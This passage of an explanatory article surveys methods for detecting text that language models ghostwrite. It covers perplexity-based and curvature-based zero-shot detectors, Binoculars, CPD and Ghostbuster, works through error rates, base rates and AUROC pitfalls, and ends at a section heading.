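# Detecting text ghostwritten by language models: methods, benchmarks and where they fail

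## What does it mean to detect ghostwritten text, and how is a detector scored?

A language model ghostwrites when it produces text that a person then presents as their own. The term comes from human ghostwriting. *Who Wrote the Book?* (Shetty, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines human ghostwriters as people who produce content on someone's behalf without authorship credit. A detector is a program that takes a finished text and returns a score for how likely it is that a machine wrote it.

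The standard example is a student who gives an essay assignment to a chatbot and hands in the result. *Ghostbuster* (Verma, Fleisig and colleagues, 2023), the paper behind an early detector of the same name, noted that many schools had restricted ChatGPT over this worry. Language models also ghostwrite books. The South African writer known as Coral Hart has published more than 370 since February 2025 and uses more than ten other pen names. Hart supplies the concept, characters and chapter outlines, AI models draft and revise the text, and a human proofreader checks the result. According to The Straits Times' *370 books in 20 months* (2026), Hart mentions the AI only when a sales platform requires it.

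Teachers, admissions offices and publishers want detectors. Hachette Book Group, for example, withdrew a forthcoming horror novel after accusations that its author had used AI (Wall, 2026, *A popular horror novel was pulled over AI concerns*). Verma and colleagues note that readers may also want to know whether a model wrote a news article before they trust it. Researchers use detectors to estimate how much of the web, or of a profession's output, is machine-written.

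A wrong answer harms some of these users much more than others. A researcher who knows a detector's error rate can subtract the expected errors from a total, but that doesn't help a novelist suspected of using AI. The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book* reports that one such novelist pointed to her drafts, handwritten notes and research as proof that she had written the book herself.

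Watermarking, a different approach, hides a signal in the text as the model produces it, so it only works if the model's developer cooperates.

### How a language model produces text

Without a watermark, a detector has to rely on traces that ordinary generation leaves in the text. Given the text so far, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. In an example from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities and adds it to the phrase. If it draws "all", the model then gives "the" a probability of 0.77 and "of" 0.02. The program produces an essay by repeating these steps a few hundred times.

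The probability of a whole continuation is the product of the probabilities at each step. For "all the" that is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 34%; for "all of" it is under 1%. Text generated from these probabilities consists mostly of tokens the model rated as likely. People don't choose words using these probabilities, and they use unlikely words more often. Perplexity quantifies this difference by measuring how unpredictable a text is to a language model, with lower values for more predictable text.

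Zero-shot detectors use such probabilities directly. Trained detectors are classifiers fitted to labelled human and machine texts, and they pick up whatever habits of wording the generation process leaves behind. Either way the evidence is indirect, because people can write predictably too. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, mentions second-language writers who rely on familiar constructions, and technical fields that encourage standard phrasing.

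### Three different tasks

"Detection" covers at least three tasks: deciding whether a human or a machine wrote a text, identifying the model that wrote it, and finding the point where a text changes from human to machine writing. *SemEval-2024 Task 8* (Wang, Mansurov and colleagues, 2024) was a research competition that included all three. The human-or-machine task in English drew 126 teams, the model identification task 70 and the boundary task 30.

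Most research is about whether a human or a machine wrote a text. Attribution, or naming the model that wrote it, is harder, partly because there are more possible answers and partly because the right one may not be on the list. *MultiGhostBench* (Greco, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of machine-written books, therefore also tests whether a method declines to name a model when the text comes from one missing from the method's training data.

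The third task is to estimate how much of a text a machine wrote. The competition simplified this by opening each text with human writing (up to half of the whole, sometimes none) and having a model continue it. Real mixtures are messier. A student may write a draft and have a model polish every sentence, which leaves no boundary between human and machine writing. Hart's books combine a human outline, machine prose and human corrections. A verdict of "human" or "machine" on such a text can't be judged right or wrong until someone decides which kinds of help count.

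Ghostwriting involves a machine that produces the text and a person who claims it. All three tasks concern only the machine's part. The text does not show whether the person disclosed the help or had permission for it.

### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A detector's raw output is a score. Someone chooses a threshold, and the detector flags every text that scores at or above it. The score is not necessarily a probability, though people may read it as one because it often appears as a percentage. Schnell lists several things that "98% AI-generated" could mean, including a rescaled model output, a percentile within a reference collection, or the fraction of sentences that look machine-written.

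Two rates describe how a detector performs at a given threshold. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of machine texts it correctly flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of human texts it wrongly flags. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates and never lowers either, so a TPR means little without its FPR. For *RAID*, a large benchmark, Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tuned each detector's threshold until it flagged 5% of the human texts, then counted how many machine texts it caught. They found that detectors could reach the very high accuracies reported at the time only at similarly high FPRs. The FPR of ZeroGPT, a commercial detector, did not fall below 16.9% at any threshold they tried.

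Measuring an FPR requires texts that are certain to be human, so researchers usually use old writing. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) ran commercial detectors on application essays from before the release of ChatGPT, so nearly every flag had to be an error. The detector GPTZero flagged very few of these essays when only its plain "AI" label counted as a flag. The same detector's FPR rose about tenfold when its "mixed" label and less confident verdicts also counted.

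Some error would remain even with a perfect detector. Schnell imagines one that has the exact probability P_H(x) of a human writing a given text x and the exact probability P_A(x) of a machine writing it, with both sources equally common. The best possible rule is to pick the source with the larger probability. It still fails whenever the less likely source was the true one, and adding up those failures over all texts gives the lowest achievable error:

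½ × Σ min(P_H(x), P_A(x))

The overlap between human and machine writing limits how accurate a detector can be. An overlap of 10% would mean an error of at least 5%, though nobody can compute the real overlap. Seeing more of the same text can only shrink the overlap or leave it unchanged, which is one reason to distrust verdicts on short passages.

### What a flag is worth

TPR and FPR are both measured on texts whose origin is known. A teacher with a flagged essay instead needs to know how likely it is to be ghostwritten. That depends on the base rate, which is the share of ghostwritten essays among all the essays checked.

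If a detector with a true positive rate of 90% checks 1,000 essays, 100 of them ghostwritten, it flags 90 of the ghostwritten essays. At a false positive rate of 1%, it also flags 9 of the 900 human essays, so 91% of its flags are correct. At a false positive rate of 5%, it flags 45 human essays and the correct share falls to 67%, which means a third of the flagged students wrote their own essays.

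The share of flags that are correct is the detector's precision. Recall is another name for the TPR. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and is low if either one is low. The table shows the same calculation for a school where only 20 essays in 1,000 are ghostwritten.

| Ghostwritten essays per 1,000 | FPR | Correct flags | False flags (average) | Precision | F1 |
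|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 90 | 9 | 91% | 0.90 |
| 100 | 5% | 90 | 45 | 67% | 0.77 |
| 20 | 1% | 18 | 9.8 | 65% | 0.75 |
| 20 | 5% | 18 | 49 | 27% | 0.41 |

In the last row, nearly three in four flags are on honest students' work, although the detector still catches the same proportion of ghostwritten essays. Schnell gets a starker result with a detector that correctly classifies 95% of machine-written essays and 95% of human-written ones. Only about 16% of its flags are correct if 1% of essays are machine-written, compared with 95% if half are.

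A flag multiplies the odds that an essay is ghostwritten by TPR/FPR. With a TPR of 90%, that factor is 90 at an FPR of 1% and 18 at an FPR of 5%. For the school with 20 ghostwritten essays and an FPR of 5%, raising the TPR from 90% to 100% would lift precision from 27% to 29%. Keeping the TPR at 90% and cutting the FPR to 1% would lift it to 65%.

Base rates this low do occur in practice. *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026) ran the commercial detector Pangram on 32,516 financial analysts' reports from 2023 and 2024, and it flagged 105 of them, about 0.3%, as containing machine-written parts. Even an FPR of 0.5% would produce around 160 false flags in a collection of that size, more than Pangram raised in total. Its FPR on these reports must therefore have been lower, but we can't tell from the count alone how many of the 105 flags were correct.

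Newer detectors can do much better than any row of the table. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that Pangram 4 flagged 2 of 20,100 web pages from a control period in which the study treats flags as errors, an FPR of about 0.01%. At that rate, the example above would have almost no false flags, but a rate measured on web pages may not hold for student essays. A low FPR also doesn't guarantee a high TPR. Pangram 4 caught 71% of the machine-written texts in the study's non-English test set.

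F1 and precision depend on the base rate, the share of texts that are machine-written, so scores from a test set that is half machine text don't apply to a classroom with a different share. Accuracy is even more misleading, because a program that never flags anything is right 98% of the time when 20 of 1,000 essays are ghostwritten.

For attribution, Greco and colleagues use macro-F1, which averages the generators' F1 scores with equal weight. A method that never recognises one of five generators can score at most 0.8, however rare that generator is in the test set.

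### Why a good AUROC can mislead

Many papers summarise a detector by its AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen machine text scores higher than a randomly chosen human text, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. It is also the area under the curve of TPR against FPR, from an FPR of 0 to 100%. A school could decently use only the part of the curve below an FPR of 1%, but that part makes up at most one hundredth of the area, so the AUROC barely reflects how well the detector works there.

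Suppose 5% of human texts score higher than every machine text, and the other 95% score lower than every machine text. The AUROC is 0.95, which looks excellent. But any threshold that keeps the FPR at 1% must be higher than every machine text's score, so the detector catches none of them.

Detectors with similar AUROCs can differ widely in how much machine text they catch at a low FPR. In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on one benchmark and tested them on others. One detector, tested on peer reviews, had an AUROC of 0.931 and caught 52.9% of machine texts at an FPR of 1%. Another, tested on academic writing, had an AUROC of 0.920 but caught only 4.2% at the same FPR, too few to be useful to someone deciding whether to accuse a student. TPR at a low, fixed FPR is therefore the figure to look for when a flag leads to an accusation.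 Measuring it reliably takes a large set of human texts, because with only 100 human essays, an FPR of 1% means a single misclassified essay.

### Distribution shift

Shen and colleagues' detectors did far better on the benchmarks they were trained on, with true positive rates between 78% and 99.9% at the same false positive rate. They did worse on other benchmarks because of distribution shift, a difference between the texts a detector is trained on and those it is tested on.

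Domain shift occurs when a detector is used on a kind of writing it wasn't trained on, such as when a teacher runs a detector trained on news articles on lab reports. Generator shift occurs when the text comes from a new model, or from an old one with new settings, such as when a student uses a chatbot released after the detector was trained. Either shift can lower the TPR. Domain shift can also raise the FPR without anyone noticing, because a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of news articles may wrongly flag a much larger share of lab reports.

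Researchers can separate the effects of domain and generator by changing one at a time. Shen and colleagues trained on nine kinds of writing and tested on a tenth, with the same pool of generators throughout, so any loss came from the domain. Greco and colleagues left one generator out of training and tested on its books. Moving a detector from one benchmark to another usually changes both at once, as it did in the 4.2% case, so the drop cannot be attributed to either one alone.

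## How do word probabilities reveal machine writing?

A zero-shot detector runs a text through a language model, called the scoring model, and records the probability it assigns to each token. These probabilities mean little by themselves because some tokens are hard to predict whether a person or a machine wrote them. Much of the progress since 2019 has come from finding better baselines to compare the probabilities with.

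### Perplexity and word ranks

The oldest approach is to average. The surprise of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability, so a likely token has a low surprise. The average surprise over a text of L tokens is its log-perplexity:

log-perplexity = −(1/L) × Σ log p(xᵢ | the tokens before xᵢ)

The example sentence "The soup was cold." has five tokens, counting the full stop. The table gives invented probabilities for every token after the first. Surprise is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2, so a probability of 1/2 is 1 bit, 1/4 is 2 bits and 1/8 is 3 bits.

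| Text so far | Scoring model's probabilities | Actual next token | Surprise (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | soup and seven other nouns, 1/8 each | soup | 3 |
| The soup | was 1/2, is 1/4, tasted 1/8, smelled 1/8 | was | 1 |
| The soup was | hot 1/2, cold 1/4, good 1/8, thin 1/8 | cold | 2 |
| The soup was cold | full stop 1/2, and 1/4, again 1/8, but 1/8 | full stop | 1 |

The surprises add up to 7 bits, an average of 1.75 per token, so the perplexity is 2^1.75, or about 3.4. The sentence is as unpredictable as a series of choices among 3.4 equally likely tokens. Suppose a person writes "The soup was thin again", and the probabilities after "thin" are the same as those after "cold". The surprises are 3, 1, 3 and 3 bits, and the perplexity rises to 2^2.5, or about 5.7. A detector that flags text with a perplexity below 5 would flag only the first sentence.

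Machine text tends to have a low perplexity partly because of how programs pick tokens. Choosing from all possible tokens sometimes produces an odd word that spoils the text, so many programs favour the most likely ones, for example by discarding all but the top 40. *GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019) presents a tool that makes this pattern visible by colouring each word according to its rank in the scoring model's predictions: green for the top 10, yellow for the top 100, red for the top 1,000 and purple for anything lower. When the scoring model was GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, human texts used words from outside the top 100 about 2.4 times as often as machine texts did.

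Ranks also worked better than raw probabilities, with an AUROC of 0.87 against 0.71 in a small test on 300 texts. The soup example suggests why. No other noun ranks above "soup", yet its probability is only 1/8 because so many nouns can follow "The", whoever is writing. The colours also helped people tell real texts from generated ones. In a trial with 35 students, accuracy rose from 54%, barely better than guessing, to 72%.

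### Comparing a text with altered copies

A text on an unusual subject can have a high perplexity even if a machine wrote it. One remedy is to compare the text with slightly altered copies of itself, which share its subject. Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, defined a score that does this:

d(x) = log p(x) − average of log p(x̃) over the altered copies x̃

DetectGPT blanks out random two-word stretches of a passage until 15% of the words are gone, then fills the gaps using T5, a model that can replace missing text. It makes about 100 such copies and uses the scoring model to compute each one's log-probability. It then subtracts the copies' average log-probability from the original's and divides this difference, d, by the standard deviation of the copies' log-probabilities.

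If the scoring model generated the text, most of the tokens were already near the top of its list, so replacements tend to lower the probability. Machine text therefore sits near a local peak of log-probability. In human writing, a replacement may just as well raise the probability. For instance, replacing "thin" with "hot" in the soup sentence cuts that token's surprise from 3 bits to 1. The value d estimates how sharply the log-probability falls around the text. It approximates a measure of curvature that is proportional to the negative trace of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives.

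The copies have to read naturally for this to work. Random tokens would lower the probability of any text, human or machine, and Mitchell and colleagues found that detection was poor when they filled the gaps that way.

DetectGPT reached an AUROC of 0.95 on news articles generated by GPT-NeoX, an open model with 20 billion parameters, compared with 0.81 for the best earlier zero-shot method. But on stories from the same model, a score based on token ranks did slightly better than DetectGPT (0.95 against 0.93).

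### Comparing each token with its alternatives

DetectGPT is slow. Changing one word changes the probabilities of all the words after it, so the scoring model has to process every copy from the start. Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, left the text as it was and compared each token with others that could have stood in the same place. A language model computes probabilities for all those alternatives anyway, so one pass is enough. The score is:

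(log p(x) − μ) / σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the total log-probability when a model draws a random token at each position, always given the real text before it.

In the soup example, the expected surprise after "The soup" is 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 3 + 1/8 × 3 = 1.75 bits. The next two positions have the same expected surprise, and the first has 3 bits because all eight nouns are equally likely. The expected total is 8.25 bits, so μ is −8.25, and σ is 1.44. "The soup was cold." has a total surprise of 7 bits and scores (−7 + 8.25) / 1.44 = 0.87. "The soup was thin again" has 10 bits and scores (−10 + 8.25) / 1.44 = −1.22.

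Four tokens are far too few to tell whether a machine wrote the text. The numerator grows in proportion to the text's length, while σ grows only with the square root of that length, so a hundred times as many tokens with the same pattern would give a score ten times as large. In Bao and colleagues' tests on real passages, machine texts typically scored around 3 and human texts around 0.

Entropy, the expected surprise of a model's predictions, is almost useless as a detector by itself. Its AUROC across five open generators was 0.505, where 0.5 is chance, while average log-probability alone reached 0.868. Fast-DetectGPT combines the two and reached 0.989, compared with 0.955 for DetectGPT. It also cut the computing time for one set of news articles from DetectGPT's 22 hours or so to about 4 minutes.

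The same kind of comparison helps with what *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) calls the capybara problem. If a user asks GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist, the answer is unsurprising given the request. But the detector has only the answer, and "capybara" and "astrophysicist" are very unlikely to appear together, so perplexity alone would suggest a human author.

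Binoculars divides the log-perplexity of the text by a log-cross-perplexity. This is the average surprise that the scoring model would register if a second model had picked the tokens:

B = log-perplexity / log-cross-perplexity

log-cross-perplexity = −(1/L) × Σᵢ Σᵥ q(v) log p(v)

The inner sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, where p is the scoring model's probabilities at position i and q is the second model's. Hans and colleagues used two closely related open models, Falcon-7B-Instruct for p and Falcon-7B for q.

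Suppose the second model swaps the two most likely tokens at each of the last three positions in the soup example, so that after "The soup" it gives "is" 1/2 and "was" 1/4. The expected surprise there becomes 1/4 × 1 + 1/2 × 2 + 1/8 × 3 + 1/8 × 3 = 2 bits, and the total over the four positions is 3 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 9 bits. "The soup was cold." then has a Binoculars score of 7/9, or 0.78, and "The soup was thin again" has 10/9, or 1.11. Binoculars counted scores below 0.901 as machine-written, so it would flag only the first sentence.

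GPT-4's capybara text had a log-perplexity of 2.20, well above the average for human writing. The odd subject made the cross-perplexity high too, and the text scored 0.73, clearly in the range for machine writing.

Binoculars detected over 90% of ChatGPT's texts at a false positive rate of 0.01% on the news, stories and student essays that Verma and colleagues collected for Ghostbuster. On the news articles, it detected 95% at that rate, compared with 65% for perplexity alone. When Fast-DetectGPT also uses two models, it subtracts the same expected surprise that Binoculars divides by, so the two detectors tend to succeed and fail on the same texts.

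### When the scoring model is not the generator

These methods work best when the scoring model is the generator itself, as it was in most of the DetectGPT tests. A teacher doesn't know which model, if any, wrote an essay, and can't run their own copy of a commercial model. Detectors therefore rely on a substitute, usually a small open model. A token that ranks near the top of the generator's predictions may rank much lower in the substitute's, which makes machine-written text look more human.

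Bao and colleagues measured how much detection worsens when the model scoring a text is not the one that wrote it. They used GPT-Neo, an open model with 2.7 billion parameters, to score texts from all five open generators. DetectGPT's average AUROC fell from 0.955 to 0.874, and Fast-DetectGPT's from 0.989 to 0.968. These averages understate the loss because GPT-Neo was itself one of the five generators.

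Text from commercial generators was harder to detect. On GPT-4 text, DetectGPT's AUROC was only 0.623, well below the 0.821 that plain average log-probability achieved with the same scoring model. The altered copies had improved detection when the scoring model was also the generator, but here they made it worse. Fast-DetectGPT did better, at 0.906. Binoculars' results varied by generator. In a March 2024 test, it missed 58% of 129 texts from GPT-4 but only 3% of 129 from Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro.

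One fix is to use a commercial model for the scoring. Average log-probability needs only the probabilities of the tokens in the text, which some companies' interfaces return. But the expected surprise is a sum over the whole vocabulary, and these interfaces return probabilities for only the few most likely tokens at each position. *Glimpse* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) estimates the missing probabilities.

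In the Glimpse paper's example, the text so far is "President", and the three most likely next tokens are "Joe" (0.37), "Biden" (0.24) and "Donald" (0.11). That leaves a probability of 0.28 for all other tokens. Glimpse doesn't have to identify the tokens that share this remainder, because the expected surprise depends only on the sizes of the probabilities. The simplest version assumes that each further probability is λ times the one before and picks λ so that they all add up to 1. Solving 0.11 × λ / (1 − λ) = 0.28 gives a λ of about 0.72, so the fourth and fifth probabilities are about 0.079 and 0.057.

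With GPT-3.5 as the scoring model, Fast-DetectGPT plus Glimpse had an average AUROC of 0.954 on five commercial generators, up from 0.906 with open scoring models. The largest gain was on Gemini 1.5 Pro, from 0.807 to 0.924. Part of the benefit came from Glimpse's estimates of the missing probabilities. When Bao and colleagues set those probabilities to zero instead, the average in a separate comparison dropped from 0.963 to 0.931.

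The results mostly fit the idea that a mismatch between the two models causes the problem. GPT-4 detected its own text better than GPT-3.5 did (0.965 against 0.941), but it did worse than GPT-3.5 on Gemini's. At FPRs below 0.1%, the most sensitive scoring model was Babbage, the smallest OpenAI model tested. Glimpse also needs an interface that returns probabilities for text the user submits, which some commercial models lacked in 2024.

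### Why predictable human writing scores as machine-written

These scores measure how likely a model similar to the scoring model would be to produce a text, not who wrote it. "The soup was cold." is an ordinary human sentence, yet Binoculars classified it as machine-written.

Binoculars adjusts for places where any writer would be predictable, such as the "4" after "1, 2, 3", because the expected surprise is low there too. But it can still mistake a person's writing for a machine's if they keep choosing likelier words than the models' predictions would give on average.

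Famous texts are an extreme case, because training data contain so many copies of them that models predict the exact wording. Hans and colleagues ran 11 well-known human texts through Binoculars, which labeled three as machine-written. The US Constitution had the lowest score, 0.76, which is its log-perplexity of 0.668 divided by its log-cross-perplexity of 0.879. Martin Luther King's "I have a dream" speech scored 0.81.

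Simple English alone isn't enough to get a text flagged. Binoculars correctly classified 99.67% of essays from a website for learners of English, and correcting the essays' grammar did not change that figure. Strings of random tokens averaged 1.35, compared with about 1 for real human writing, so gibberish scores as more "human" than text people wrote.

### Scoring each token with and without its context

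The detectors described so far assume that machine text is more predictable than human text, at least relative to the alternatives, but this is false for some recent generators. In *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) used Falcon-7B to score texts from two open OpenAI models. Average log-probability had an AUROC of 0.028 for the smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, which means human text was nearly always more predictable. For the larger GPT-OSS-120B, the AUROC was 0.783. Reversing the rule to flag less predictable text would therefore work for the smaller model but fail for the larger one.

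Their own detector, context perturbation discrepancy (CPD), dates from November 2026. Unlike DetectGPT, which alters the text, CPD alters the context. Falcon-7B scores each token twice, once with all the text before it and once with only the token before it. The gain from context is the difference between the two log-probabilities. If "cold" has a probability of 1/4 after "The soup was" but 1/64 after "was" alone, the gain is 4 bits.

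As with perplexity, the raw number needs something to stand against. CPD works out the average gain over all possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities in full context. This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The score for a text is:

CPD = Σ (gain − expected gain) / σ

Here σ is the standard deviation the total gain would have if every token came from the model's own full-context predictions. On GEN, a benchmark with text from eight open models, human texts averaged 0.06 and machine texts 4.57. So the earlier context helped about as much in human writing as Falcon-7B's own predictions implied, and it helped more in machine writing.

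Tang and colleagues compared CPD with seven other zero-shot detectors on three benchmarks, GEN, DetectRL-X and HART. DetectRL-X has text from DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Qwen-Max, and HART has text from six models, including older ones such as GPT-3.5. The table gives AUROCs for four of the detectors.

| Detector | GEN | DetectRL-X | HART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | 0.430 | 0.555 | 0.758 |
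| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.470 | 0.694 | 0.908 |
| Binoculars | 0.464 | 0.684 | 0.911 |
| CPD | 0.942 | 0.919 | 0.983 |

Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT do well on HART but perform slightly worse than guessing on GEN. CPD does well on all three, and most of its advantage comes from subtracting the expected gain. Without that step, its AUROC on GEN falls to 0.584.

Combining the full-context and short-context parts of the score also improves detection on DetectRL-X, where each part alone has an AUROC of about 0.72 and the two together reach 0.918. On GEN, the short-context part accounts for nearly all of the score's performance, with an AUROC of 0.928 alone. Machine-written tokens in GEN were harder to predict from the previous token than the model's full-context predictions implied.

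At a false positive rate of 5%, CPD detected 80% of the machine-written texts on GEN, 66% on DetectRL-X and 93% on HART, an average of 79.6%.

CPD's accuracy also depends on the length of the text, the scoring model and the language. Given only the first 64 tokens of longer texts, it caught 40% of machine texts on average, compared with 80% when given the first 256. Replacing Falcon-7B with Falcon-7B-Instruct as the scoring model lowered the AUROC on GEN from 0.942 to 0.804. A threshold set for a 5% FPR on GEN wrongly flagged 11.8% of human texts in Spanish, and in Arabic it caught only 23% of machine texts. The newest generators in the three benchmarks date from 2025, so it is unclear how well CPD would detect text from the models in use by late 2026.

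## How does Ghostbuster work, and what did its tests show?

Fast-DetectGPT, Binoculars and CPD each use one formula designed by researchers to turn token probabilities into a score. Ghostbuster also uses token probabilities, but a program searches for useful formulas by trying them out on labelled human and machine texts. Verma and colleagues posted the first version in May 2023, half a year after the release of ChatGPT. They described the task as detecting ghostwritten text and tested their detector on news, stories and student essays. Its scores are now dated because the machine texts all came from 2023 models, but the tests are still useful because they varied the domain, the prompt and the generator separately.

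Verma and colleagues designed Ghostbuster as a compromise between two kinds of detector that struggled with unfamiliar writing. A detector that used only perplexity was too crude, and in some domains it did worse than random guessing. Classifiers built on neural networks such as RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that researchers often adapt for sorting texts, could learn complex patterns but tended to overfit, picking up quirks of the training texts that don't hold elsewhere. Ghostbuster is also a trained detector, but its classifier receives only a short list of numbers, most of which describe how predictable the text is.

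### From token probabilities to a verdict

Ghostbuster first runs the text through four language models, each of which gives every token a probability. The unigram model ignores context and uses only how common the token is in general. The trigram model takes the two preceding tokens into account. The other two, ada and davinci, are versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 that use all the preceding text. Unlike ChatGPT, neither had extra training to follow instructions. OpenAI has since retired both, according to its *Deprecations* list. This stage produces four vectors, each a list with one number per token.

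The second stage combines up to three of the vectors. The program can add, subtract, multiply or divide two of them token by token, or compare them and record a 1 wherever the first is larger and a 0 elsewhere. It can then combine the result with a third vector. Finally, it reduces the combined vector to a single number, called a feature, such as the average, the variance, the largest value or the average of the 25 largest values.

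The table uses invented probabilities to show one possible feature for the sentence "The soup was cold." The feature subtracts ada's probability from davinci's, then checks whether the difference is larger than the trigram model's probability.

| Token | Trigram | ada | davinci | davinci − ada | Larger than trigram? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| soup | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.125 | 0.075 | 1 |
| was | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0 |
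| cold | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 1 |
| full stop | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0 |

The feature's value is the average of the last column, 0.5. This is the share of tokens where davinci improves on ada by more than the two preceding words would have predicted. If the person had instead written "The soup was thin again", and davinci gave "thin" and "again" no more probability than ada did, the last column would read 1, 0, 0, 0 and the feature would drop to 0.25.

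Many such features are possible, so the program chooses among them by forward selection. It tries each feature alone and keeps the one that best separates the labelled texts. It then tries each remaining feature together with the first, keeps the best addition, and so on. A feature that nearly duplicates an earlier choice adds little, even if it works well alone. This shortcut skips most combinations, so it can miss two features that only work as a pair.

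In the third stage, Verma and colleagues added seven features that they had designed by hand and fitted a logistic regression to the whole set. Logistic regression gives each feature a weight w, adds up the weighted features and a constant b, and converts the total z into a number between 0 and 1:

z = b + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

With the single feature above, a weight of 8 and a constant of −3, "The soup was cold." has a z of 1 and a score of 0.73, while "The soup was thin again" has a z of −1 and a score of 0.27. Fitting the classifier means finding the weights that bring scores on the training texts as close as possible to 1 for machine texts and 0 for human ones.

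### Matching human and machine texts

The human texts were news articles from a collection of Reuters journalism, sample student essays from the website IvyPanda, and stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people write fiction in response to each other's ideas.

Verma and colleagues had ChatGPT write a counterpart to each human text on the same subject, so that a detector couldn't tell the two apart by topic. For stories, they reused the prompts the human writers had followed. The news articles and essays had no prompts, so ChatGPT first wrote a headline for each article or an assignment for each essay, then wrote its own version from that.

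They also controlled for length by asking for about as many words as the human text had. Otherwise, a detector might learn only that chatbots write shorter essays than students do. *Are AI Detectors Good Enough?*, a later survey of datasets by Gritsai, Voznyuk and colleagues (2024), suggests that the control worked on average. Machine texts in the Ghostbuster collection have a mean length of 3,345 characters, and human texts 3,391. In M4, another widely used dataset, human texts are about twice as long as machine texts (3,162 against 1,588). Individual texts in the Ghostbuster collection match less closely, since the median is 3,440 characters for machine texts and only about 2,900 for human ones.

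The full collection has 3,000 human texts and 18,000 machine texts, six for every human one. The extra versions, which come from differently worded prompts and from Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, allowed separate tests of prompts and generators.

The machine texts in the Ghostbuster collection seem to have fewer crude giveaways than those in most such datasets, which would make it a fairer test of a detector. Gritsai and colleagues trained the same kind of classifier on each of 18 datasets and measured its F1 on 1,000 texts from each. It scored 0.910 on the Ghostbuster data, compared with 0.987 on M4 and 0.998 on HC3, an early collection of ChatGPT answers. Only five datasets were harder. They also replaced many words with synonyms and measured how far this moved each text in a language model's internal representation. The human and machine texts in the Ghostbuster collection moved by almost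 the same amount, whereas those in HC3 differed much more. However, they concluded that every dataset they examined failed at least one of their checks.

The readers Verma and colleagues tested had trouble telling the texts apart. They were right 59% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. But *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) found that frequent users detect machine text accurately.

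### Familiar and unfamiliar domains

Verma and colleagues trained Ghostbuster on all three domains and tested it on other texts from them. It reached an F1 of 99.0 (on a scale of 0 to 100), ahead of 98.1 for a RoBERTa classifier trained on the same data and 93.1 for GPTZero. They then trained it on two domains and tested it on the third. DetectGPT, which had to score ChatGPT's text with a different model, averaged 57.4 in this comparison. The table gives the results for the two trained detectors.

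| Test | Ghostbuster F1 | RoBERTa F1 |
|---|---|---|
| All domains in training | 99.0 | 98.1 |
| News left out of training | 97.9 | 88.3 |
| Stories left out | 95.3 | 95.7 |
| Essays left out | 97.7 | 71.4 |
| Average of the three left-out domains | 97.0 | 85.1 |

The RoBERTa detector trained on news and stories scored an F1 of 71.4 on essays, which made it not much more useful than flagging every essay. On a test set that is half machine text, flagging everything gives a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, for an F1 of 66.7. A school could not have predicted this weak result from the detector's score of 98.1 on familiar domains.

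A school would also want to know the FPR, which can't be calculated from the F1 score alone. With equal numbers of human and machine texts, an F1 of 99.0 is compatible with any FPR from 0 to about 2%, depending on how many of the mistakes were false flags rather than missed machine texts. An F1 of 97.0 is compatible with an FPR of up to about 6%, which would be far too high for a school where few essays are ghostwritten.

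Hans and colleagues criticised the Ghostbuster paper, arguing that F1 and AUROC alone are not enough to judge a detector. They ran Ghostbuster on its own three datasets and counted how many machine texts it caught at a false positive rate of 0.01%. At that strict limit, Binoculars caught more than a version of Ghostbuster that had not been trained on the domain being tested, even though Binoculars was not trained on any ChatGPT text.

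### New prompts, a new generator and short texts

Ghostbuster remained accurate when the prompts changed. Verma and colleagues had ChatGPT write texts in different styles or for different reading levels, and Ghostbuster's F1 on these was 99.5, which was 2.1 points higher than the best earlier detector's. This is reassuring for essays, since no training set can include every way a student might word a request. But these texts still came from ChatGPT, the model whose writing Ghostbuster had been trained to recognise.

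Changing the generator lowered Ghostbuster's F1 more. On texts by Claude, whose writing was not in the training data, it fell to 92.2, still 4.4 points higher than any earlier detector's. If Ghostbuster classified the human texts almost perfectly, as its other scores imply, it missed about one in seven of Claude's texts. A school would have no way of noticing these, because they would look the same as honest essays.

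Ghostbuster also performed worse on documents of fewer than 100 tokens, as one would expect when most of its features are averages. Suppose the soup feature averages 0.5 in machine texts and 0.4 in human texts, and a detector flags anything above 0.45. If the tokens were independent of each other, chance alone would misclassify about 2% of 400-token texts, 16% of 100-token texts and 31% of 25-token texts. Combining many features helps, but in a short text they all come from the same few tokens.

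Ghostbuster is less accurate on short texts, especially those from unfamiliar domains, where Verma and colleagues report F1 scores between 75.6 and 93.1. They think length also explains most of a poor result on short essays by non-native speakers. Texts in the main datasets average roughly 550 words, so the scores of 97 and above apply to complete essays and articles, not to paragraph-long homework answers.

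### Why the simpler classifier transferred better

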